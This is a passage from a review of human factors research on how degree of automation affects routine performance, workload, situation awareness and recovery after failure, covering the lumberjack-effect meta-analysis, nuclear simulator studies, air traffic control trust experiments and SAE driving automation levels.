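|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
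| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Two of these figures differ from ones in the paper. Its text gives an average of +0.03 for the second task, but the eight individual values average +0.29, which is also the figure in its table. The paper also gives p = 0.056 for workload, but the t value reported with it (1.284 with twelve experiments) corresponds to a p of about 0.11. The workload result also depends on the doubtful sign of the box experiment. If workload in that experiment fell as automation increased, the mean becomes −0.38 and p drops to about 0.02.

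More automation gives better results while it works and worse results when it fails. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the farther they fall. They conclude that the data "fairly conclusively confirm" it.

The evidence for the first half is strong. The evidence for the second half depends more on the choice of a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would double the p values to about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness. A one-tailed test is defensible when theory predicts the direction of the effect, as Bainbridge's argument did. But some researchers had found that people with more automation recovered better, so the opposite result was possible.

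The two averages for performance also come from different sets of experiments. The best place to look for a trade-off is the eight experiments that have values for both routine and return-to-manual performance. In seven of them, tau is higher for routine performance, and in the eighth both values are zero. More automation improved routine performance in all seven, but it harmed return-to-manual performance in only four. In the other three, return-to-manual performance stayed about the same or improved.

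### A boundary between analysing and choosing

The researchers suspected that the step from analysing information to selecting an action matters more than the others. On the ward, this is the difference between a screen that reads "probably bleeding" and one that reads "give one litre of fluid". They argued that people understand a situation better when they have to work out an action themselves, much as people remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them. A doctor who has been choosing treatments based on a displayed diagnosis would be better prepared to carry on when the screen fails.

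Recommendations are also harder to get right than diagnoses. A diagnosis of bleeding is correct if the patient is bleeding, but the right recommendation about surgery also depends on how harmful it would be to operate needlessly or to miss a bleed. A doctor can therefore accept a program's estimate of the probability of bleeding and still reject its recommendation to operate.

Six of the eighteen experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary. The researchers report a much larger trade-off in these six, with a mean tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The six published values for routine performance average +0.74, a small discrepancy that slightly strengthens their claim. The −0.90 is a bigger problem because it reads as a result from six experiments, but only two of them have a value for return-to-manual performance.

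| Experiment | Tau for return-to-manual performance | One of the six? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (1995) | −0.84 | No |
| Box task (1999) | +0.03 | No |
| Later experiment by Kaber, Endsley and a colleague (2000) | −0.41 | No |
| Fault management (2002) | −0.33 | No |
| Fault management, second publication (2002) | +0.33 | No |
| Level against time (2004) | 0 | No |
| Air traffic controllers (2005) | 0 | No |
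| Life support, by day and after a night awake (2011) | −1 | Yes |
| Life support (2012) | −0.82 | Yes |

The nine values average −0.34, as published, and the last two average −0.91. Both come from experiments that used the same simulation at the same Berlin laboratory, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors worked on them. The other seven values average −0.17, with a one-tailed p of about 0.14. There is no reason to exclude the two experiments, but the general finding that automation harms recovery depends heavily on them, and the claim about the boundary depends on them entirely.

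These experiments are also poorly suited to showing where the boundary lies. In the 2012 experiment, students who had received recommendations recovered as well as those who had received only diagnoses. The harm appeared at the next level of automation, where the aid carried out the actions. Manzey and colleagues call even this evidence weak, because the harm showed up in how well students controlled the oxygen level but not in how quickly or accurately they found faults. One simple explanation is that students with the first two aids practised controlling the system by hand during every repair, while the third aid did this for its users for two hours.

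The 2011 experiment compared an aid that diagnosed with one that acted. No group received only recommendations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an aid choosing an action from the effect of it carrying the action out. Its 32 students did one session by day and another at night, after more than twenty hours awake. Those who had used the acting aid had considerably more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, while the others did not. Because the experiment compared only two aids, its tau could only be −1, 0 or +1. It therefore entered the average at the most extreme value possible, based on a barely significant difference that involved sleep-deprived people.

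An earlier experiment with essentially the same task even suggests the opposite. Manzey and colleagues recount that people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it recovered better than people whose aid only recommended, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the groups were under different time pressure and practice effects were strong, so this result is also hard to interpret.

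The better evidence for the boundary concerns automation that gives wrong advice rather than automation that stops working. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Inaccurate information made the pilots' decisions worse with both aids, but more so with the one that recommended a response. An experiment on military command decisions had a similar result, with the greatest harm when the aid named a single best decision.

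This difference did not appear in the 2012 experiment, however. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, near the end of the aided blocks, it misled 43 per cent of the students who received only diagnoses, 50 per cent of those who also received recommendations and 36 per cent of those whose aid carried out the actions. These differences are not significant. The boundary remains a reasonable hypothesis, and keeping people involved in choosing actions may well be good advice, but the figure of −0.90 adds little evidence for the boundary.

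### What ranks cannot show

Ranks don't show how large an effect is. In the 2012 experiment, the acting aid saved about seven and a half seconds per fault compared with the other aids, but tau would still be 0.91 if it had saved twenty. This is a serious limitation for a designer, who has to weigh the routine benefit of automation against the loss from a failure multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a pump that treats patients by itself saves two minutes in each routine case, compared with one that waits for the doctor, but when it fails, the doctor needs sixty more minutes to recover from the failure. The pump saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than one case in 31. If recovery took only six extra minutes, the pump would save time overall as long as it failed in fewer than one case in four. In both situations, an experiment comparing the two pumps could produce a tau of +1 for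 routine performance and −1 for recovery.

Ranks are also weak evidence of whether harm grows steadily with the degree of automation. The 2012 experiment has a fairly strong negative tau for situation awareness, −0.71, which is exactly the value that results when manual control ranks highest and all three aids tie (τ = −3 / √(6 × 3)). The responses to the wrong diagnosis fit this pattern, because 13 of the 14 students in the manual group identified the same fault correctly. If the coders used those responses, the tau reflects whether students had an aid, not how much the aid did.

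The students also did not answer questions about the situation, as they would have under SAGAT. The meta-analysis counts errors such as following wrong advice as indirect signs of lost awareness. Of the eighteen students who followed the wrong diagnosis, eleven had opened all the information they needed to reject it. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake, so they may have looked without taking it in. That is arguably a loss of awareness, but it differs from not knowing the state of the system because a machine has been running it.

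An optimum in the middle is even harder to detect. If the middle one of three levels gives the best result and the other two tie, one pair of levels agrees, one disagrees and one is tied, so tau is zero, as it would be if automation had no effect.

The researchers rejected the idea, put forward by Endsley and her colleagues, that medium levels of automation are best. They argued that each increase in automation seems to bring more risk on return to manual work, so no range offers the benefits without added risk. They are right that the averages don't support a general rule in favour of medium levels. But tau is a poor test of such a rule, and the data don't show that the risk rises at every step. In the 2012 experiment, adding recommendations to diagnoses did not measurably worsen performance on return to manual work, but it did not measurably improve speed either. Both the gain in speed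 and the loss in manual performance appeared when the aid began to act.

The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the coding. It treats differences that fall short of significance as ties, so a small experiment can miss a real effect and enter the average as a zero. Every experiment also counts equally, whatever its size. The researchers found no evidence that participants' expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks or the quality of the displays changed the trade-off, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed an effect.

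In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt whether the ranking method supports any conclusions about the effects of automation. Their main objection is that fourteen of the eighteen experiments used students, from whom designers can learn little about skilled professionals. Some professionals have since produced contrary results in a nuclear control room simulator. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of professional operators was a drawback.

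### Later pooled analyses

No later meta-analysis appears to have repeated the comparison across degrees of automation, though some cover related topics. In Johnson's meta-analysis of adaptive automation, only two of the 35 studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled only studies of drivers.

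*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies and reports a moderate association between better situation awareness and better performance. This makes it more plausible that lost awareness contributes to poor recovery, but the analysis does not compare degrees of automation, so researchers still rely on the 2014 figures. For example, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a recent study of how people take over after a failure, cites them as its evidence for the lumberjack effect.

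## Nuclear control rooms and the dispute over the trade-off

The contrary results came from licensed nuclear operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether the lumberjack effect also occurs when experts do complex work. They had crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole power plant and its control room.

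### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing automation from a computerised procedure system. The procedure set out the steps for testing the plant's relief valves, which release excess pressure. The test involved opening and closing sixteen small pilot valves and checking that the relief valves closed again.

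During the half-hour test, one pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue, because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. The right response was to close a separate block valve. A second fault followed later, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the relief valves back into use, so the crew risked losing coolant unless it closed the block valve quickly. The stuck valve and the second fault differed between scenarios.

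| Measure | Prediction as automation increases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | No measure |
| Handling the failure | Worse | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |

Degree of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores (p = 0.01), a large effect in the opposite direction to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the trade-off to complex work.

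Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test and that its designers had not originally planned it as one. The first row of the table supports their objection, because an experiment without a score for routine performance can examine only half of the trade-off.

### What has to fail?

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the kind of failure tested, because the valve broke while the procedure system worked as designed. On the hospital ward, this would be like a tube coming loose from a working pump. They wanted to see how crews coped when the procedure system stopped working or suggested a wrong step. If an aid helps people manage faults and does not itself fail, more of it might well help them manage faults better.

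In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that overly narrow definitions of failure limit what experiments can explain. Automation depends on sensors and other equipment, so it can follow its rules correctly but act on false information. In 2009, for example, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines jet to cut engine power during the approach, and the aircraft crashed. By 2024 the two researchers had begun simulator experiments on how operators respond to such failures.

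They have a good case for including such failures in the research, since an operator loses the automation's help whether the cause is a software bug or a bad valve. But the stuck valve did not make the procedure system give bad advice. The experiment shows how crews solved a plant problem when the system could not continue, but not whether they would have caught a mistake by the system itself.

The four conditions also probably did not cross the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. An operating procedure already specifies the actions and their order, whether a crew or a computer carries it out, so automating it mainly changes who performs the steps. The crew seems to have made the most important decision, to close the block valve, at every level of automation. If choosing actions keeps people prepared for a failure, the crews may therefore have stayed prepared in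 all four conditions.

The null result still counts somewhat against the trade-off. In the Berlin life-support experiment, recovery was worse once the aid carried out actions, and the nuclear automation also carried out actions. One difference is that the students had only recently learned their task, while the operators had professional training and experience. Half an hour of automated valve testing was very unlikely to weaken the operators' skills. Bainbridge was concerned about operators who spend years monitoring automation, and neither experiment could test the effect of that.

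### Can eight crews show that an effect is absent?

With only eight crews, a finding of no effect on performance is hard to interpret. In a simple comparison of two conditions, that many crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations of the within-crew differences. The chance is less than one in four for a difference of half a standard deviation. The experiment could therefore have missed a loss of performance that a plant operator would care about. It had a better chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on awareness, so the result is some evidence against a very large loss.

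Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two further scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This is better evidence than the original eight crews alone, but the analysis could still have missed smaller effects, and a high p value does not show that an effect is zero. A confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any harm that matters in practice would be more convincing.

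Another problem is that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so after the first one a crew had reason to expect another. The researchers respond that crews did not simply learn the answer. Some never found the block valve, and others found it late or failed to use it again promptly in a later scenario. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but crews may still have expected the failure, and surprise is a large part of what makes real failures dangerous.

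### What the operators knew

The awareness result depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant parameters on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers scored only whether these ratings agreed with those of plant experts.

Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. An operator could also score well from general knowledge of the plant. Because the questions came at the end, a crew that was confused when the valve first stuck may have worked out the answers by then.

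The researchers avoided freezing the simulation because interruptions disturb realistic work. They developed the questionnaire as a cheaper successor to an eye-tracking measure, which had correlated moderately with a freeze test in two earlier studies. That correlation supports the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire. Their complaint about double standards is fairer, since the 2014 meta-analysis itself accepted indirect signs of awareness.

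Better awareness under more automation is plausible, since the box task had a similar result. But Tao found the reverse when comparing paper, electronic and computer-based versions of nuclear emergency procedures. Situation awareness was poorer at the high level of automation, although performance was better and mental workload was lower. This is close to what the trade-off predicts for normal operation. The two experiments used different procedures and automation, so there is no simple way to decide between their results.

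The operators' ratings also support the trade-off. As automation increased, they rated their cooperation with it as worse and felt more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave these ratings too little weight. The researchers answer that the operators may have disliked the automation because it was new, and that the trade-off is a prediction about performance, not opinions. Both explanations fit the ratings. Crews may work harder to stay informed when they distrust an aid, so their unease might even have protected their performance.

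### Are levels any use to a designer?

This experiment was part of a wider argument about whether designers should use levels of automation at all. David Kaber, who ran the box and gauge experiments with Endsley, reviewed the weaknesses of the approach in 2018 but wanted to improve it. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) proposes descriptive accounts of how people respond to different levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks for design. Kaber accepted that individual experiments had given inconsistent results, but he called levels "handy" and argued that the field should hesitate to discard them without a replacement.

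Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail would not fix the idea. They began with the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not relied on students, which show no consistent pattern. The table gives the experiments' rank correlations with degree of automation; a dash means no value.

| Participants | Routine performance | After a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (2001) | +1 | – | – |
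| Air traffic controllers (2005) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military personnel, futuristic task (2007) | 0 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel outside their specialty (2009) | −0.82 | – | 0 |

The four values for routine performance average about +0.05, compared with about +0.7 for the other twelve experiments that measured it. Even the well-supported half of the trade-off, that more automation improves routine performance, therefore rests mostly on studies of students. But the table is weak evidence that experts show a different pattern, because only the pilots and controllers were clearly working in their own field. The 2009 experiment had six participants and the 2007 one had three per level, so their zeros may only mean that the experiments were too small to detect an effect. Only one value from professionals covers performance after a failure, which is not enough to establish or refute the trade-off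 in complex work.

Their next premise, which follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, because their behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can fully predict. If so, adding detail to a model of a student's task will not make it apply to a power plant. They doubt that the field could ever collect the huge amounts of data on human performance under specific conditions that researchers would need instead.

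If complex systems are as unpredictable as this premise implies, results from one nuclear simulator may not transfer to another plant, let alone to a cockpit. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore need some regularities to hold across complex systems, and which ones do is an empirical question. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often point to the factors in their model, including lost awareness. Such reports show that professionals can fall out of the loop, but not how often this happens or whether less automation would have prevented more accidents than it caused.

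Jamieson and Skraaning also describe practitioners who tried levels and gave them up. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of cockpit automation. The airlines later revised them because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions independently and in many combinations. In oil drilling, a group of engineers spent five or six meetings on the 1978 scale and the ten levels from the box task. Nobody said yes when a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone found the concept useful.

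These cases are good evidence against describing a complicated system with one number. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that separate levels for each function or stage would describe the cockpit better, but they worry that researchers would end up treating every system as a special case. Even if a scale describes a system poorly, automation can still affect how well people recover when it fails. The airlines stopped ranking combinations of functions without finding that pilots recover equally well from failures in all of them.

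Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, took a position closer to Kaber's, arguing that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some concerns about its use in design. The evidence supports a modest version of this view. Levels and stages are useful for stating exactly what two designs do differently, and the trade-off is a good reason to test what happens when the automation stops. But designers cannot use either to predict how much worse a trained crew will perform with one design than with the other.

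Levels of automation also do not address some design questions. While working on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with a single one that coordinates the rest. They also had to decide whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should do so openly. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

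### Making the automation visible

Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to work inductively. They build prototypes, test them with professionals in realistic simulators and look for design principles in the results. One principle they have tested is transparency, which in human factors means that operators can see what the automation is doing, what its goal is and what it can do.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, operators performed better with displays that showed the activity of automation in individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The third experiment used automation that took control and carried out procedures, with dedicated displays showing its activity, and did not find the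 same benefit.

This limit matters because many newer systems resemble the automation in the third experiment. A display of a controller's activity can sit beside the equipment an operator is already watching, while a separate display for an automatic agent gives the operator one more thing to watch. That might explain the difference, but the third experiment changed both the automation and its display, so it cannot identify the cause. The army aviators who worked with adaptive automation also understood events better with a plainer display.

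Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found similarly mixed evidence for the leading model of what automatic agents should show. The model, from US military research, calls for displays of an agent's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. Some experiments found the predicted gains in performance or trust, but others did not, and effects on workload and situation awareness were mostly weak or absent. Designers had also interpreted the model differently, placing the same kind of information at different levels of the model, so the experiments did not all test the same thing.

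The word "transparency" causes confusion because in fields such as computer networking it has the opposite meaning, that a system works so smoothly its users do not notice it. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing through" the automation, as opposed to "seeing into" it, and use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the danger. The aircraft had an automatic function that could push its nose down. Emails between the developers and the regulator show that it was intentionally designed to be invisible to pilots. In two fatal crashes, false readings from a sensor activated the function repeatedly, and the pilots had to fight it.

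*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues from aviation cases like these that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation works as designed and still produces an unsafe result. That advice applies at any level of automation, but the nuclear experiments suggest that it is easier to follow for a valve controller than for a system that runs the whole procedure.

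## Trust and recovery from failure in simulated air traffic control

In the nuclear simulator, operators felt more out of the loop as the automation did more, but it was unclear whether this feeling had hurt the crews or kept them alert. To test whether such feelings predict recovery, researchers need ratings taken before the automation fails and data from enough people and failures. Griffiths, Bowden, Wee and Loft, of the University of Western Australia, collected both for *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025). They hoped that an adaptive system could one day use people's states to predict poor performance and adjust the automation in time to prevent it.

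### Two kinds of help and six failures

The participants were 204 university students. Each controlled a sector of airspace that usually contained about eight aircraft, accepting aircraft as they entered and handing them off as they left. The hardest part was spotting conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Conflicting aircraft in the simulation were always at the same altitude on converging paths, but some such pairs would pass safely, so students had to work out how close the two would get. When a student clicked on a conflicting pair, one of the aircraft climbed 1,000 feet.

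Half of the students had lower-degree automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. This narrowed the search, but the students still had to judge and act for themselves. The other half had higher-degree automation, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft to a new altitude, and recorded the change in a log.

After half an hour of manual practice, each student did three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. Both kinds of automation handled 24 of these correctly, making them 80 per cent reliable. In the other six, the automation did not highlight the pair or did not move an aircraft, but its status display still showed it as active. The student had to notice and step in. If they didn't, an alarm sounded once the two aircraft were too close.

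The table compares the two groups. Cohen's *d* is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The values for conflicts caught, workload and engagement are calculated from the published t statistics.

| Measure | Result | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Higher with higher-degree automation | 0.95 |
| Time to resolve a conflict the automation missed | 12.1 seconds longer with higher-degree automation | 0.46 |
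| Share of these conflicts caught | No significant difference (p = 0.14) | 0.21 |
| False alarms | More with lower-degree automation | 0.63 |
| Workload | Tended to be higher with lower-degree automation (p = 0.08) | 0.25 |
| Task engagement | Tended to be higher with lower-degree automation (p = 0.05) | 0.28 |
| Fatigue | No significant difference | – |

A twelve-second delay matters because an aircraft at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the minimum separation. The delay fits the second half of the lumberjack trade-off. The experiment could not test the first half because it did not score how well students and automation handled conflicts while the automation worked. It also had no group that worked by hand throughout, so it cannot show whether either kind of automation made recovery worse than having none.

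For conflicts caught, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* is about −0.07 to 0.48, so the difference could be as large as the one in speed.

The gap in trust is the largest effect in the table. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average student with higher-degree automation trusted it more than about 83 per cent of the students with the lower-degree kind trusted theirs. Both kinds were 80 per cent reliable, but the lower trust may have been an accurate judgement of a less helpful aid. The lower-degree automation also highlighted eighteen pairs that came close without conflicting, so at most 24 of its 42 highlights, or 57 per cent, marked a real conflict.

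### Compared with other people, or with oneself

The simulation paused every three minutes for students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10, which gave thirty sets of ratings per student. Only a fifth of the pauses came shortly before a failure, so students could not tell from a pause that a failure was coming. For each failure, Griffiths and colleagues averaged the two most recent ratings and tested whether the averages predicted how the student would cope.

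A trust rating of 7 can be high in two senses: high for this group of people, or high for this person. The researchers separated them with two scores:

between-person trust = the student's average − the average of all students

within-person trust = the student's last two ratings, averaged − the student's own average

Suppose that the average of all students is 6 and that two of them give these ratings before a failure.

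| | Own average | Between-person score | Last two ratings | Within-person score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 8 | +2 | 6 and 7 | −1.5 |
| Student B | 4 | −2 | 5 and 6 | +1.5 |

Student A still trusts the automation more than student B does (6.5 against 5.5), but A's trust is lower than usual and B's is higher.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* uses typing as an example. People who type faster tend to make fewer errors because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster than usual. Similarly, finding that trusting people recover well would not show that raising someone's trust helps them recover.

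For an adaptive system, the within-person score is more useful, because the system has to detect changes in the operator on duty. Differences from one failure to another for the same student made up about 63 per cent of the variation in whether students caught a failure and 85 per cent of the variation in how fast they resolved it. Some of that is presumably luck, and some conflicts were probably harder to see than others.

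Across both kinds of automation, a one-point rise in trust above a student's own average multiplied the odds of catching the next failure by 1.36. A student who normally catches 70 per cent of failures would then catch 76 per cent. A one-point rise in workload divided the odds by 1.75, which would lower the same student's rate to 57 per cent, and a one-point rise in fatigue divided them by 1.40. Being more trusting than other students did not predict how many failures a student caught, but students who were more tired than others caught slightly fewer.

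No rating predicted speed in this combined analysis. Four states, two kinds of comparison and two outcomes made sixteen tests. Four were significant, all for catching failures. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so at least one of the four effects is probably real, but it would be risky to rely on any single one.

### The earlier experiment found the opposite

The same four researchers had earlier tested 102 students with the automation that resolves conflicts itself (*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, 2022). When students trusted it more than they usually did, they were slower to deal with the next conflict it missed, but only if their average trust was at or above the group's average. Among those with high trust, each one-point rise in trust added 9.79 seconds to their response.

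The higher-degree group of 2025 was a deliberate repeat with the same automation, number of students and university, but the main results did not replicate.

| Change from a student's own average | 2022 | 2025, higher-degree group |
|---|---|---|
| More trust | Slower recovery if average trust was medium or high | No effect |
| More fatigue | Faster recovery if average fatigue was low (5.24 seconds per point) | No effect |
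| More workload | No effect | Fewer failures caught (odds divided by 1.51) |

Griffiths and colleagues did not think an extra hour of judging conflicts by hand before the 2025 experiment could explain this, because students in the two experiments caught failures about equally often and equally fast. The 2025 students did report more fatigue and workload, which may have hidden the fatigue effect and made the workload effect easier to detect. That is plausible, but it does not explain the change in the trust effect.

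One of the two results for trust is about speed and the other is about catching failures, so they are not exact opposites. A speed score can be misleading because it includes only the failures that a student caught. If a student catches two failures, after 20 and 40 seconds, and misses a third, the average is 30 seconds. Catching the third after 90 seconds would be a better performance, but it would worsen the average to 50 seconds.

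The results also came from different types of automation. In 2025, the benefit of trust appeared among students with highlighting, for whom a one-point rise in trust multiplied the odds of catching a failure by 1.54. No benefit appeared among students whose automation resolved conflicts. This suggests that trust helps when automation only points things out, and has no effect or does harm when automation acts, but the effect may be the same size in both groups even though it was significant in only one. When the researchers tested this directly, letting the effect of trust vary with the type of automation did not improve their predictions.

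### Better prediction or less checking

Both kinds of automation were equally reliable in all three scenarios, so a rise in trust could not have reflected an improvement in the automation and could only have made a student's opinion more or less accurate. If a rating of 8 means that a student believes the automation works 80 per cent of the time, a student who goes from 5 to 7 is becoming better calibrated, and one who goes from 8 to 10 is becoming worse calibrated. This would explain why, in 2022, rising trust slowed only the students who already had at least average trust. However, the experiments cannot show who was overtrusting, because nobody knows what percentage a student has in mind when choosing 8.

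When people trust automation more because they have learned what it does, their trust may be a sign that they can predict it better. A student who understands the highlighting expects it to mark every converging pair at the same altitude, so a pair that isn't highlighted stands out. Griffiths and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for the 2025 result.

Trust is more likely to reduce checking when a person's own work no longer requires them to look. Students with highlighting had to examine the highlighted pairs however much they trusted the system, because they had to resolve the conflicts themselves. When the automation resolved conflicts, students could stop comparing aircraft and almost everything would still go well. This explanation fits both experiments, but the researchers did not record where students looked.

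Research on drivers shows that people can check automation more when they trust it less. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put forty people in a simulated car that drove itself while they could watch videos. Average trust was 5.7 out of 7 on a calm drive and 3.8 on a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and money at stake. People spent 42 per cent of their time looking at the video on the calm drive and 27 per cent on the other. These are averages, though, and danger could have reduced both trust and video-watching without one causing the other. Ebinger and colleagues note that earlier driving studies disagree on whether trust and monitoring are correlated. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, cite evidence that trust may not predict whether people detect automation failures.

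Trust ratings follow recent events as well as reliability. In a classic experiment by Lee and Moray, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over sixty trials and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose gradually while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. More recently, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reported that trust did not follow changes in an aid's reliability, even though participants received immediate feedback on their performance. Someone's trust rating can therefore rise simply because nothing has gone wrong for a while, which is not a good reason to stop checking the automation.

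The 2025 result could also be explained without trust affecting performance. Griffiths and colleagues analysed each state in a separate model, so the apparent effect of trust may have been due to workload or fatigue. A briefly overloaded student might rate the automation lower and then miss the next failure because of the overload. Practice could produce a similar pattern if students came to trust the automation more over the ninety minutes while also getting better at spotting conflicts. The models the paper describes have no term for elapsed time.

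A test of situation awareness would help to separate these explanations, because participants' awareness of the traffic should be higher if they were predicting better and lower if they were checking less. The researchers left it out because it would have lengthened and interrupted the task. They also acknowledge that repeated self-ratings may be impractical at work, and that the findings need testing with experts in realistic simulators. Professional controllers have years of experience with particular tools, so a one-point change in their trust may mean something different from the same change in a student who has just started using the automation.

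For now, trust would make a poor trigger for adaptive automation, because the 2022 result would lead a designer to reduce automation when trust rose, whereas the 2025 result would make falling trust the concern. Workload has somewhat better support. In the 2025 experiment, students with both kinds of automation caught fewer failures when workload rose, but the 2022 experiment found no such effect. Even if workload were a dependable signal, handing more of the job to the automation might relieve an overloaded person but also slow their response to the next failure.

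### Helping people notice

Another approach is to make failures easier to notice, however much people trust the automation. The same laboratory tried combining the two kinds of automation. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and had the automation fail once. The table compares each group's rate of missing the failure with that of the group that had only automatic resolution.

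| Automation | What failed | People who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting alone | Highlighting | 42 points more |

When the highlighting kept working, people also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than with automatic resolution alone, because they could see which pair to look at. When the highlighting failed too, it seems to have drawn their attention away from the pair they needed to notice. The combination is therefore safest when the two parts are unlikely to fail together. If both take their altitudes from the same faulty source, the highlighting will fail when the automatic resolution does, and people can't use it as a check.

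The last row is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, in which students with highlighting recovered faster and caught about as many failures. The number of failures may explain the difference, because only students who faced six could learn that some conflicts would not be highlighted and that they needed to search the other aircraft. If so, lower-degree automation protects people only after they learn how it fails.

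Bowden, Long and Loft tested a different remedy, voluntary checking tools, in *Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools* (2024). Unlike permanent highlighting, these tools let a busy person skip a check that isn't worth the time. But someone has to decide to use them, and a person who trusts the automation too much sees the least reason to do so.

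## Partly automated driving

Drivers use partial automation for months or years, while the students in the air traffic simulator used theirs for an hour and a half. Researchers can also record what drivers do on real roads.

### What the driver still has to do

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard six-level scale for cars.

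| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No Driving Automation | At most warns or steps in briefly, for example with emergency braking | Drive |
| 1. Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the other, and watch the road and the system |
| 2. Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the system, and step in whenever necessary |
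| 3. Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over on request, or after an obvious fault such as a broken suspension |
| 4. High Driving Automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions and stops safely if it has to | Nothing; the person may sleep |
| 5. Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

A higher level does not always require more capable technology. SAE International notes that airport shuttles on enclosed routes reached Level 4 decades ago, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology. The levels also describe a person's assigned role rather than their behavior, so someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is neglecting that role.

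Levels 2 and 3 are the most informative for studying recovery, because a driver who has been neither steering nor controlling the speed may suddenly have to do both. At Level 1 the driver still does one of the two, and at Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over. At Level 2 the driver has to notice that something is wrong, as the students had to when the automation missed a conflict. At Level 3 the car has to detect the problem and signal the driver to take over. Level 2 experiments therefore test both monitoring and recovery, while Level 3 experiments mainly test recovery.

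### Workload and attention at Level 2

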